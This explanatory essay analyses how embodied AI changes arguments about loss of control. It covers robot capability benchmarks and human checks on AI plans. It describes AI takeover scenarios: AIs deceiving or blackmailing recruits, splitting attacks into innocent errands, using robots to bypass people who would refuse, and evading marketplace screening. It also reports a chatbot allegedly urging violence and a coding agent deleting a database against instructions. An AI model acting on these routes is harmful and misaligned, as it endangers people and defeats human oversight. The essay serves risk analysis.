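# Embodied AI and loss of control: how bodies, first-hand experience and self-maintenance change the risk

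## What embodied AI is, and the loss-of-control argument it changes

Embodied AI, also called physical AI, is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts on it through a machine it controls. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots and inspection drones. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Most arguments about it were developed for software that learned from human writing and acts through a screen. Models of the same family now steer vehicles and move robot arms, and having a body strengthens some steps of those arguments and weakens others, to varying degrees.

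### The basic terms

A sensor turns something physical into a signal, as a car's parking camera does. An actuator turns a signal into a physical effect, like the motor that spins the drum of a washing machine. A washing machine has both sensors and actuators, but it isn't embodied AI because it runs through a fixed programme. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automation, which follows a preset sequence in an orderly setting, from embodied AI, which has to choose an action in a disorderly one. For example, a driverless taxi has to choose what to do when it comes upon roadworks that are not on its map.

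Usage is looser than that suggests. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place the field where classical robots and software agents overlap, and they concede that the name is partly a marketing device. They also include learning in their definition, saying that embodied systems "learn through perception and action". The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* (2026) reserves "embodied AI" for the intelligence that a body collects from its surroundings, and uses "physical AI" more broadly for software controlling machines. Many robots don't learn from what they do, though a reader of these texts could easily conclude that all of them do.

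A robot foundation model is a large model that has learned from broad data and turns instructions and sensor readings into robot actions. For example, if someone tells a household robot to put the plates away, the model works out the movements. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, describes such models as systems "trained to think and physically act". Many of them are vision-language-action models. A chatbot writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small chunk of text. A vision-language-action model also predicts tokens, but it works from a sequence of images and words, and some of its predicted tokens stand for movements that the robot's motors carry out. Because the two kinds of model have so much of their design in common, they also share weaknesses. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which the kinds of prompts that get chatbots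 to ignore their safeguards also worked on robots.

Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. A common example is a chatbot that learned to pander to users' opinions because its developers trained it to give answers that users approve of. "Pursues" here describes behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that scientists still can't say what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, so in practice alignment research works on what the systems do.

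Loss of control can happen without misalignment. An everyday example is a car on ice, which keeps sliding when the driver turns the wheel even though nothing in the car is pursuing a goal. Misalignment can also occur without loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that developers might keep an unaligned system under control if their safety measures are good enough.

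### The argument in four premises

The starting case is a language model that learned from human text and answers prompts. It can affect the world only through people who act on its answers. Whatever aims it has come from human writing and from people's ratings of its answers. Its operator can switch it off, and the servers it runs on need technicians and a power station. Leading models of 2026 already go beyond this, acting as software agents that operate browsers and whole computers. They also learn partly by trial and error, in training that rewards them for completing tasks.

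There is no canonical version of the argument that such systems might escape human control, but four premises cover it:

1. The system pursues aims that conflict with ours.
2. It can cause large physical effects.
3. People cannot stop or correct it in time.
4. It can keep going without them.

Premise 1 can hold even if the AI has no malice and its developers chose its goal well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives an example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent still played competently, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot. The report calls this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguishes it from goal misspecification, where developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want.

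The report also names three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. Propensity roughly corresponds to premise 1, and capability and environment together cover premises 2 and 3. The sceptics it cites mostly dispute the later premises. Some think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Neither group has to believe that developers will solve misalignment.

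A team at the research organisation RAND reached a similar list by working out what an AI system would need in order to wipe out humanity. In Scientific American, the team gives four requirements: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems such as chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human support. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. The first requirement is stricter than premise 1, since a system might also kill people as a side effect of doing something else. Persuasion is presumably on the list because a system without a body needs people to do physical work for it, so a system that ran enough robots would need less human help.

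Premise 4 is needed for a permanent defeat, but not for a disaster. A system that meets only the first three premises could black out a region or release a toxin, and the harm would remain even if the system lost power the next day. A lasting takeover needs premise 4 because chips fail, power stations need fuel and repairs, and as long as people do that work, they can stop. The RAND team gives a further reason why extinction needs it: even after society had begun to collapse, causing extinction would take follow-up actions, with nobody left to carry them out for the system. A single blow that left no survivors would need no follow-up, but it would be very hard to achieve. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls AI that could keep running and multiplying after every human had died "self-sufficient".

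The lesser disasters are well represented in the literature. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The other eight are blackouts and other infrastructure failures, engineered pandemics, a war, a cyberattack, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. The paper sorts outcomes into "deviation", which is easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control, which is hard and expensive to contain, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as an event can be. Premises 1 to 3 seem to be enough for the first two grades. Even premise 1 isn't always needed, because the paper allows for malfunctions in systems whose aims are fine.

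Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence from 19 studies on eight properties that would contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They rated it "weakly plausible" overall, which they say describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. Only two of the studies covered replication, and their findings conflicted. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. None of the eight properties is about hardware, and replication in this literature means copying code and model weights to another server.

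### Whether the published definitions require a body

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The fuller wording, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, lists possible sources of the risk. These include misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking, but not embodiment.

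The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition of loss of control, which requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency planning on the difference between the extremely costly cases and the impossible ones. It adds that even if control can't be regained, humans need not go extinct, and might live on at the margins of a world they no longer run.

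The two definitions classify some real cases differently. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The European definition arguably covers this case, since the users could not reliably direct the system. The international report's definition doesn't, because they regained control easily. Similarly, only the European definition would arguably cover a driverless taxi that kept driving for ten minutes after a remote command to pull over, until its battery ran flat.

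In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Staying in control therefore requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The intervention need not be physical. A schoolteacher can be in control of a class, and a political party can be in control of a country, without anything an engineer would recognise as a control mechanism. They also argue that disruption alone can make people lose control, without any AI gaining it.

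None of these definitions requires a body. In the European version, premise 3 is sufficient by itself, so people could lose control of a harmless system. A body matters to the argument only to the extent that it makes one of the four premises more or less likely to hold.

The four premises leave out a second way to lose control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) distinguishes losing control *of* AI, when a system gets past its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, when people gradually hand over their decisions. Robots could also contribute to the gradual handover, but it can happen without a conflict of aims or a failed attempt to stop a system.

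### Three additions that come under one name

"Embodied" usually covers three separate additions to a model that works only through a screen. The first is actuators. The second is learning from its own experience, that is, from data the system produces by acting and observing what follows, rather than from material people made. The third is self-maintenance, which means keeping itself powered, repaired and working. A machine can have any of these without the others, as five examples show.

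| | Actuators | Learning from own experience | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Wheels, brushes, suction | Very little; it maps the rooms | Recharges itself, and the owner does the rest |
| Driverless taxi | Steering, brakes, motor | Partly, when the company retrains the model on its cars' driving data | Almost none |
| Trading agent | None | Often, from its gains and losses | Can pay for its own computing, in some cases |
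| Automated laboratory | Pumps, heaters, robot arms | Yes, if it picks each experiment from the last result | Almost none |
| Humanoid robot | Arms, legs, hands | Partly; much of its training data comes from people | Very little |

Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI* counts the Roomba vacuum cleaner as physical AI. Of the four machines with actuators, the Roomba arguably does the most to maintain itself, since it drives back to its dock when its battery runs low. Yet people don't worry that it will take over. Self-maintenance on that scale adds to the loss-of-control argument only if the other premises also hold.

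The trading agent has no body, but it may come closer to supporting itself than the humanoid does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes projects, Conway and Moltbook, in which software agents pursue goals with a high degree of autonomy and even earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. These agents maintain themselves by paying a data centre, where technicians do the physical work.

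Humanoids are mostly not the most complete case of embodied AI, though they look like it. One ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record, but it followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane. Barez (2026) notes in *AI robots can go rogue* that a human crew followed behind in case something broke. The automated laboratory gets less attention than it should. It can learn from every experiment it runs, and its actuators handle chemicals. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson's examples of physical harm include a laboratory system that makes and releases hazardous compounds by accident, intentionally or on command.

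Each addition bears mainly on a different premise. Self-maintenance bears on premise 4, because a system that can't keep its own hardware working depends on people who can. It also affects premise 3, because most of today's robots eventually stop when their batteries run out, and a machine that recharges itself lacks that safeguard. It is disputed whether self-maintenance also bears on premise 1 by giving a machine a stake in its own survival. The rival view, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. If that is right, a system with no body could have the same reason to resist shutdown.

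Learning from first-hand experience affects premise 1. A model that learns from human text also picks up human norms, at least as patterns to imitate, but a system that learns from the results of its own actions keeps whatever behavior earned a high score, whether or not people would have approved of it.

Actuators affect premise 2. Today an AI system that aims at some harmful physical event often has to get a person to bring it about. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* predicts that robot foundation models will remove this bottleneck. Actuators also affect premise 3, in both directions. A robot is in one place, where somebody can reach it and cut the power, but a drone that shuts down in mid-air can fall on people below. An AI system could also gain a body it didn't start with. RAND researchers raise the possibility that, once there are millions of robots, a software update could put AI-enabled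 adversaries inside them.

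## Acting through machines instead of through people

A screen-bound system has no actuators, so it mostly has to get people to help it cause the large physical effects in premise 2, and people can refuse. According to the human-intermediary argument, their ability to refuse gives us real protection against a misaligned system, and capable robots would remove that protection.

### The human-intermediary argument

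*The Case for Physical AI Safety* gives the example of an AI that tries to deploy a bomb or bioweapon, because someone has hacked it or because it is misaligned. A language model would have to persuade people to do key parts of the work. A robot foundation model with a good enough body could collect the components, assemble the weapon and carry it to a crowded place by itself.

Each person the language model approaches can refuse to help, and can also call the police. This check doesn't require anyone to have already noticed that the system's aims were bad, so it could still work after alignment training and monitoring had both failed.

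The grantmaker Coefficient Giving makes a similar case in a 2026 research note. It says that AI now causes physical harm mostly through humans, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to agree. The hope that soldiers would refuse to carry out a coup rests on the same idea. At the other extreme, Coefficient Giving imagines an autonomous army that can reach remote islands and maintain itself without human help. This army has both actuators and self-maintenance, but only the actuators matter for getting around a refusal. Coefficient Giving adds in a footnote that much less than an army could be catastrophic, for instance a system that could attack particular world leaders or run a biology laboratory by itself.

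The argument is mostly about the future. The white paper concedes that today's leading AI systems would "certainly" find it easier to get people to do a physical task than to get a robot to do it, because robots have so much trouble handling objects. It also suggests that a body could make a system more persuasive, since people may be readier to trust an expressive machine in the same room. In that case, robots would reduce the number of people a plan needs and make the rest easier to recruit.

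### The storage unit near Miami airport

The white paper's real-world example comes from a lawsuit that Joel Gavalas filed against Google in federal court in California in March 2026 over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. The account below is based on press reports of the complaint's allegations.

Jonathan Gavalas began using Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he came to believe the chatbot was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. On 29 September he drove to the area with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck that was supposed to be carrying a humanoid robot to serve as the chatbot's body. According to *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026), Gemini allegedly told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" and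 leave no witnesses. The truck never came, and Gavalas went home.

The Miami Herald reports that the companies and places Gemini named were real. Two days later the chatbot allegedly sent him back to the same storage centre for a medical mannequin that it described as its body. He tried to get in and failed. He died by suicide the next day.

Google told Chow that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play, and that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times. According to the complaint, Gavalas once asked Gemini whether they were role-playing, and it told him they were not.

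The white paper concludes that if a robot had been in Gavalas's place, "the human bottleneck would not have stopped the AI". The case doesn't seem to support the implication that the human bottleneck did stop it. According to the complaint, Gavalas neither refused nor reported the plan. He turned up armed, waited, and went back two days later. The plan failed because there was no truck, and it would have failed for the same reason with a robot.

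The case is better evidence about failed checks than about misalignment. The human check can fail, and so can the checks behind it: the complaint says that Gavalas's messages set off 38 "sensitive query" flags inside Google, and that the company never restricted his account. As for misalignment, a footnote in the white paper says that the behaviour grew out of a long conversation with one person, and that its authors know of no evidence that current language models pursue such goals without such a conversation.

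An earlier British case also involved a chatbot and one troubled man, not a recruited group. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts how Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot in 2021 that he meant to kill the Queen, and the chatbot called this "very wise". Police found him in royal grounds with a crossbow and arrested him. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason Chail acted, though the plan seems to have been his own.

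### How much protection people give

The fewer people a plan needs, the less likely it is that a refusal will stop it. Suppose a plan needs n people, each of whom refuses with probability 0.2 regardless of what the others do, and a single refusal ruins the plan. The probability that it goes ahead is 0.8^n, which is about 11% for ten people and 64% for two. If robots took over eight of the ten jobs, the plan would be about six times as likely to go ahead, even though nobody had become more willing to help.

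The model overstates how well people work as a safeguard, partly because it assumes that every refusal ends the plan. Most people who turn down an odd job just don't reply, and the planner can ask somebody else. Suppose that of every hundred people asked, 80 accept, 15 decline silently, and 5 report the request. If the planner keeps asking until someone accepts or reports, the chance of filling each job without being reported is 80/85, or about 94%. The chance of filling ten jobs this way is about 55%.

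People's decisions also aren't independent, because everyone involved in a plan sees similar evidence about it. Suppose half of all plans look harmless, so nobody refuses, and the other half look suspicious, so each person refuses with probability 0.4. The average refusal rate is still 0.2, but a ten-person plan now succeeds about half the time, and nearly all the plans that succeed are ones that looked harmless.

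A planner can also choose whom to ask. It might look for people who badly need money, or people who already believe what it tells them. If this selection brought the refusal rate down to 2%, ten people would all say yes 82% of the time.

| Assumption | Two people | Ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Each refuses independently with probability 0.2 | 64% | 11% |
| The planner replaces those who decline, and 5 in 100 report it | 89% | 55% |
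| Half of plans look harmless, and in the rest each person refuses with probability 0.4 | 68% | 50% |
| The planner picks people who refuse with probability 0.02 | 96% | 82% |

Finally, people can refuse a plan only if they know about it. Krook describes how an AI agent could split a terrorist attack into errands such as renting storage space and buying tickets to a match. Each errand is legal, and someone given only one would have no reason to object. Criminal law calls such a person an innocent agent. In an old English case that Krook cites, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, who did not know the apple was poisoned.

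Other factors make it harder for the planner to rely on people. People talk to each other and can change their minds, so a plan that takes weeks gives each participant many chances to report it. Keeping participants ignorant can also lead to mistakes, since a courier who doesn't know that a package matters may leave it out in the rain. These effects are hard to quantify, and the 0.2 was only an illustration. The model is right that extra participants are a disadvantage to the planner, but we can't use it to estimate how large the disadvantage is.

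### The objection that an AI doesn't need robots

Many people who worry about AI takeover think the danger doesn't depend on robots. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can use only the Internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them, so we should also worry about a large population of AIs without bodies.

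Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates of computing costs, he calculates that the computers used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves.

He then sets out how these copies might get physical power:

- They earn money, for example by trading on financial markets or doing research.
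- They recruit human allies. Some they deceive or blackmail, and to others they make sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge.
- The allies rent servers and buy property. On paper it all belongs to humans, so the authorities may find it hard to see what is going on.
- From this base the AIs recruit more people, develop weapons and break into computer systems around the world, including those that control military equipment.

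Karnofsky assumes that AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with each other to do it, and he says explicitly that he is asking only whether they could win. If both assumptions hold, his objection seems right about how a takeover could begin, because hundreds of millions of copies could approach an enormous number of people and would need only a tiny fraction to agree.

Later in the scenario, however, the AIs do use machines. They operate robots remotely, set up robots to make military equipment, and get unwitting people to manufacture robots with back doors. The objection shows only that an AI system doesn't need a body at the start. Robots could still make a difference, because a system that already had them could skip some of the recruiting, which is the part of the plan most likely to attract attention. The AIs would also need people to keep their hardware running until machines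 could do it.

Breaking into computers is the part of this scenario with the most evidence. Krook cites a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Chinese hackers used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations. People directed the operation, but Claude did most of the work autonomously, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that OpenAI's own agents carried out in July 2026. The hack shows that people can lose control of AI systems that have no bodies.

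Neither break-in had a physical target, but many pumps, valves and vehicles now take commands over a network. An AI system that got into such a network could operate the machines on it without anyone having decided to give it a body.

### Agents that hire people

Paying people is simpler than persuading them to join a cause. Krook argues that researchers have been wrong to assume that physical crime by AI requires advanced robotics. An agent with a credit card and an account on a freelancing site can hire someone to drive, lift things and talk to strangers. It can also ask people about things it can't sense, such as whether the food a courier is carrying smells spoiled.

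Since February 2026, software agents have been able to post jobs on RentAHuman, a marketplace built for this purpose, and pay the people who do them. Krook reproduces an advertisement in which an agent asks for someone to meet "my human David" with a cold Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports that 99 of the 303 job offers publicly visible on the site on 20 February, about a third, had arrived through channels meant for software. A person can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI wrote the offers. The count also leaves out offers from software that operates the ordinary website. The median pay was $25 per worker.

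Some offers were clearly abusive, such as paying people to open email accounts in bulk or to impersonate someone else in job interviews. One automated system posted seven offers for people to phone an organisation and send the answers to a web address, where a program collected them. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a caller like this could be gathering information for an attack without knowing it. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining "I need a body", and 31 people applied.

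Workers on the site had almost no way of knowing who they were working for. The field meant to show what kind of employer posted a job was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 offers, including all those that came through the software channels. A worker who would refuse to help an AI system with something shady would have to find out both that the employer was an AI system and that the job was shady.

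However, the marketplace wasn't a very impressive substitute for a body. The offers drew tens of thousands of applications, but employers had filled at most about 300 of some 12,000 places. People could do roughly nine in ten of the jobs remotely, so most of the offers weren't for physical action. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarises how Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself on the site for $5 an hour. No agent contacted him, so he began to apply for jobs. One agent offered $110 for delivering flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. After two days he had earned nothing.

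This evidence is from the site's first weeks, and the business has since changed. In its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, Rentahuman describes agents hiring people to pick up supplies and organise local events, and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. It also pays people to record themselves doing household chores. Robotics companies use the recordings as training data, so some of the people now doing physical work for AI agents are helping to develop robots that could replace them.

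Marketplaces, like workers, can refuse jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that looked for signs such as requests to move the conversation to another messaging app. The rules caught 51 abusive offers among the 303 and wrongly flagged one harmless offer. They worked so well partly because the abuse was crude, and a careful poster could reword an offer to get past them. Still, a marketplace can see every errand an account orders, while each worker sees only one. An agent that split a plan into innocent-looking errands would have to spread them over several accounts or sites to keep anyone from seeing the whole plan.

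### An agent that orders work from an automated laboratory

An agent that hires people is not embodied AI, however much it gets done, because people aren't machines. Cloud laboratories are harder to classify. Customers send in experiments through software, robots carry them out, and the customers get data back.

OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find cheaper recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. GPT-5 proposed a batch of experiments, the lab's robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next batch. In six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 different reactions. The accompanying paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that this cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the previous best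 method, and raised the amount of protein per litre by 27%.

GPT-5 received measurements from the laboratory, so it meets the sensing part of the definition of embodied AI. Whether it controlled the robots is less clear. It presumably chose what to mix and left the movements of the robot arms to other software. That doesn't rule out control, because the model that plans a humanoid robot's actions often leaves the individual joints to other software too. Ginkgo's ownership of the robots doesn't matter either, since a driverless taxi counts as embodied AI even though a company owns it.

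For the loss-of-control argument, it matters whether a person has to approve the model's decision before it has a physical effect. If orders go straight to the robots, the model and the laboratory together are embodied AI, and the paper in effect treats them that way by calling the combination an "autonomous lab". If a member of staff reads every order and can reject it, the model is a screen-bound system with a human intermediary. The same model could be in either position depending on how a laboratory handles its orders, and a laboratory could change that in an afternoon.

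Orders are also hard to review when there are 36,000 reactions. In practice, a reviewer would approve a whole batch, or a type of experiment, and trust that nothing dangerous was hidden in it. Such approval is a much weaker safeguard than the consent of a technician who mixes each sample by hand and might wonder what it is for. Coefficient Giving's open questions include the risk from automated cloud laboratories and what controls could contain it.

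### Whose consent is still needed

Actuators reduce the number of people who have to agree to a plan. How much this helps the plan depends on which people they replace. Suppose a plan has ten physical steps. Eight are errands that look innocent, and a hired person refuses each with probability 0.02. The other two, such as releasing a toxin, reveal the plan, and anyone asked to do one refuses with probability 0.9. If people do all ten steps and a single refusal stops the plan, it succeeds less than 1% of the time.

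If robots that work perfectly do the eight errands, the plan needs only two people instead of ten, but its chance of success is still 1%. If the robots do the two revealing steps instead, the plan needs eight people and its chance of success rises to 85%.

An AI system without a body can therefore use money and deception to get people to run errands, but these work much less well when the person doing the job can see what it is for. The system could still use threats, or find somebody as deluded as Gavalas allegedly was, but it would have to keep that person cooperating until the work was done. Few of today's robots could reliably do such a step in an unfamiliar place, so for now a system with this plan would still have to find two people willing to help.

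## How capable and reliable AI-controlled robots are

Using robots for steps that people would refuse works only if the robots can do them. In late 2026, whether they can depends heavily on the task. Robots move goods around warehouses with very few failures, but most robots still struggle to load a dishwasher.

### From a camera image to a motor command

A vision-language-action model (VLA) works in short rounds. For a robot arm in a kitchen, one round goes roughly like this:

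1. A camera photographs the scene. The model divides the picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers.
2. The model converts the instruction, say "put the plate on the stove", into numbers of the same kind, so that it can process the picture and the words together.
3. It predicts a short run of action tokens. A common format has seven: three for how far the hand should move in each direction, three for how it should turn, and one for the gripper.
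4. Ordinary control software turns these seven values into signals for the motors in the joints.
5. The arm moves a little, the camera takes another picture, and the next round begins.

Each action token stands for a point on a scale. If 256 tokens cover a range of ten centimetres, neighbouring tokens are about 0.4 millimetres apart.

*The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes a popular way to build such a model. Developers start with a model that already handles images and text, and reassign the least-used tokens in its vocabulary to movements. People then steer a robot through many tasks by remote control, and the developers train the model to reproduce those movements. Other designs add a separate network, called an action expert, to produce the movements.

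A language model can also control a robot by calling functions that engineers have written, such as "drive to the kitchen" or "take a photo". The model chooses which functions to call and in what order, and the code in each function controls the robot's movements. The model can't do anything that the engineers didn't write a function for, whereas a VLA can in principle make any movement its arm allows.

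A language model can also steer the robot directly instead of calling functions. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested both methods on a two-armed robot with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. When Astra chose from a list of predefined motions, it succeeded 25% of the time on the simpler of two tests. When it used the camera images to steer the arms directly, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder test, and each attempt cost about $5.

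Many robots combine a planner with a vision-language-action model (VLA). According to SiliconANGLE, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 uses a reasoning model to break a chore into up to several hundred steps and a VLA to turn those steps into low-level motor commands.

### What the tests of 2026 found

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks in February. It looked at the robot that did each task best, whatever its shape, and sorted the tasks into five levels.

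| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Taking a person through a building, delivering food |
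| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items in a warehouse, navigating underwater |

Robots are better at getting around than at handling things, because getting around requires less precision. A robot that is ten centimetres off course can still cross a room, but it can't pick up a glass. Warehouse picking is an exception because companies can arrange the building to suit the robot. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time. In contrast, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the failure rate for household tasks at roughly 88%.

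These findings predate a jump in what general language models can do with robots. As recently as July, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found in *Claude plays robotics* that language models directly controlling a simulated arm completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. None of the models could get a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. OpenAI has since released Astra, and Williams (2026) describes in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and got a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge after five iterations.

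Later, more systematic tests used a benchmark from the robotics company XDOF, in which real two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. Over ten tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

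The average combines very different results on different tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no robot finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Real robots are harder still. The top language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks tracked by Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 worth of computing. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, calculates that the top model would finish nine in ten within a year if progress continued at its pace since September, and about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. The faster estimate extrapolates from less than three months of data, and the gap between the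 two is a fair measure of how uncertain near-term progress is.

The best-known result from a working factory comes from Mercedes-Benz, where Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids in Hungary and Germany picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed. One Gemini model kept track of the job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA that Google DeepMind announced in November, moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%, but 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many trials there were or how long they lasted. The number of trials matters because if the robots succeeded in 24 of 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%, while if they succeeded in 480 of 500, it would probably be between 94% and 98%.

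*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoid robots in 2024 and cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. The projected figure is equal to less than 2% of the roughly 5 million industrial robots in use, most of which repeat a single task. Shipment figures also don't show how much humanoids can do without a person steering them.

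### What 99% reliability means

A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right makes 100 mistakes a day, as Rachman and colleagues point out. To make only one mistake a day, it would have to get 99.99% of them right.

Mistakes also add up within a job. If a job takes 50 movements, each succeeds 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins it, the robot finishes the job only about 61% of the time. If the robot noticed and corrected nine out of ten mistakes, it would finish about 95% of the time. Some mistakes are harder to correct than others, and a dropped flask of acid is harder to deal with than a dropped towel. For many jobs, then, how often the robot makes mistakes matters less than whether it notices them and whether they can be undone.

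Even robots this unreliable could be useful to a misaligned AI system if the alternative is relying on people. In the earlier ten-step plan, using perfect robots instead of people for the two steps that give the plan away raised its chance of success from less than 1% to 85%. If each robot step succeeds only 41% of the time, as in XDOF's test, the plan succeeds about 14% of the time, which is still far more often than with people.

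A robot that fails at a step can often try again because, unlike a person who refuses to help, it won't report the plan to the police. One retry at each step raises the plan's chance of success to about 36%. These figures overstate the robots' reliability, since XDOF's machines work at fixed stations and a real plan would probably take them somewhere unfamiliar. Still, the comparison suggests that even unreliable robots could let an AI get around a person's refusal.

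### Data, transfer, speed and power

Chatbots learned from an enormous amount of text people had already written, but there was no comparable record of robot movements, so companies have to make one. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a roboticist explains that somebody typically steers the robot through a task hundreds of times before a model can learn it. General language models avoid part of this work because they already have knowledge from text, images and code. Playground believes that AI companies have also begun to train these models specifically for robots, but can't confirm it from public results.

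Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, the ability to do a task with new objects or in a new place without much retraining. For example, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a door with a key, but the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned that particular lock. The company has better evidence of transfer for tidying bedrooms. It trained a model on data from about 104 homes and reports that the model could then tidy homes it had never seen.

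A robot whose skills transfer poorly to new settings can still be useful in a factory, which can stay the same for years, but a robot involved in a takeover attempt couldn't count on familiar surroundings. Poor transfer therefore protects us from misaligned robots more than their success rates in familiar settings would suggest, though developers of household robots are trying to improve it.

Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, though they can work longer hours. In a 20-hour day, a robot that is three times slower does nearly seven hours of human work, and one that is ten times slower does two.

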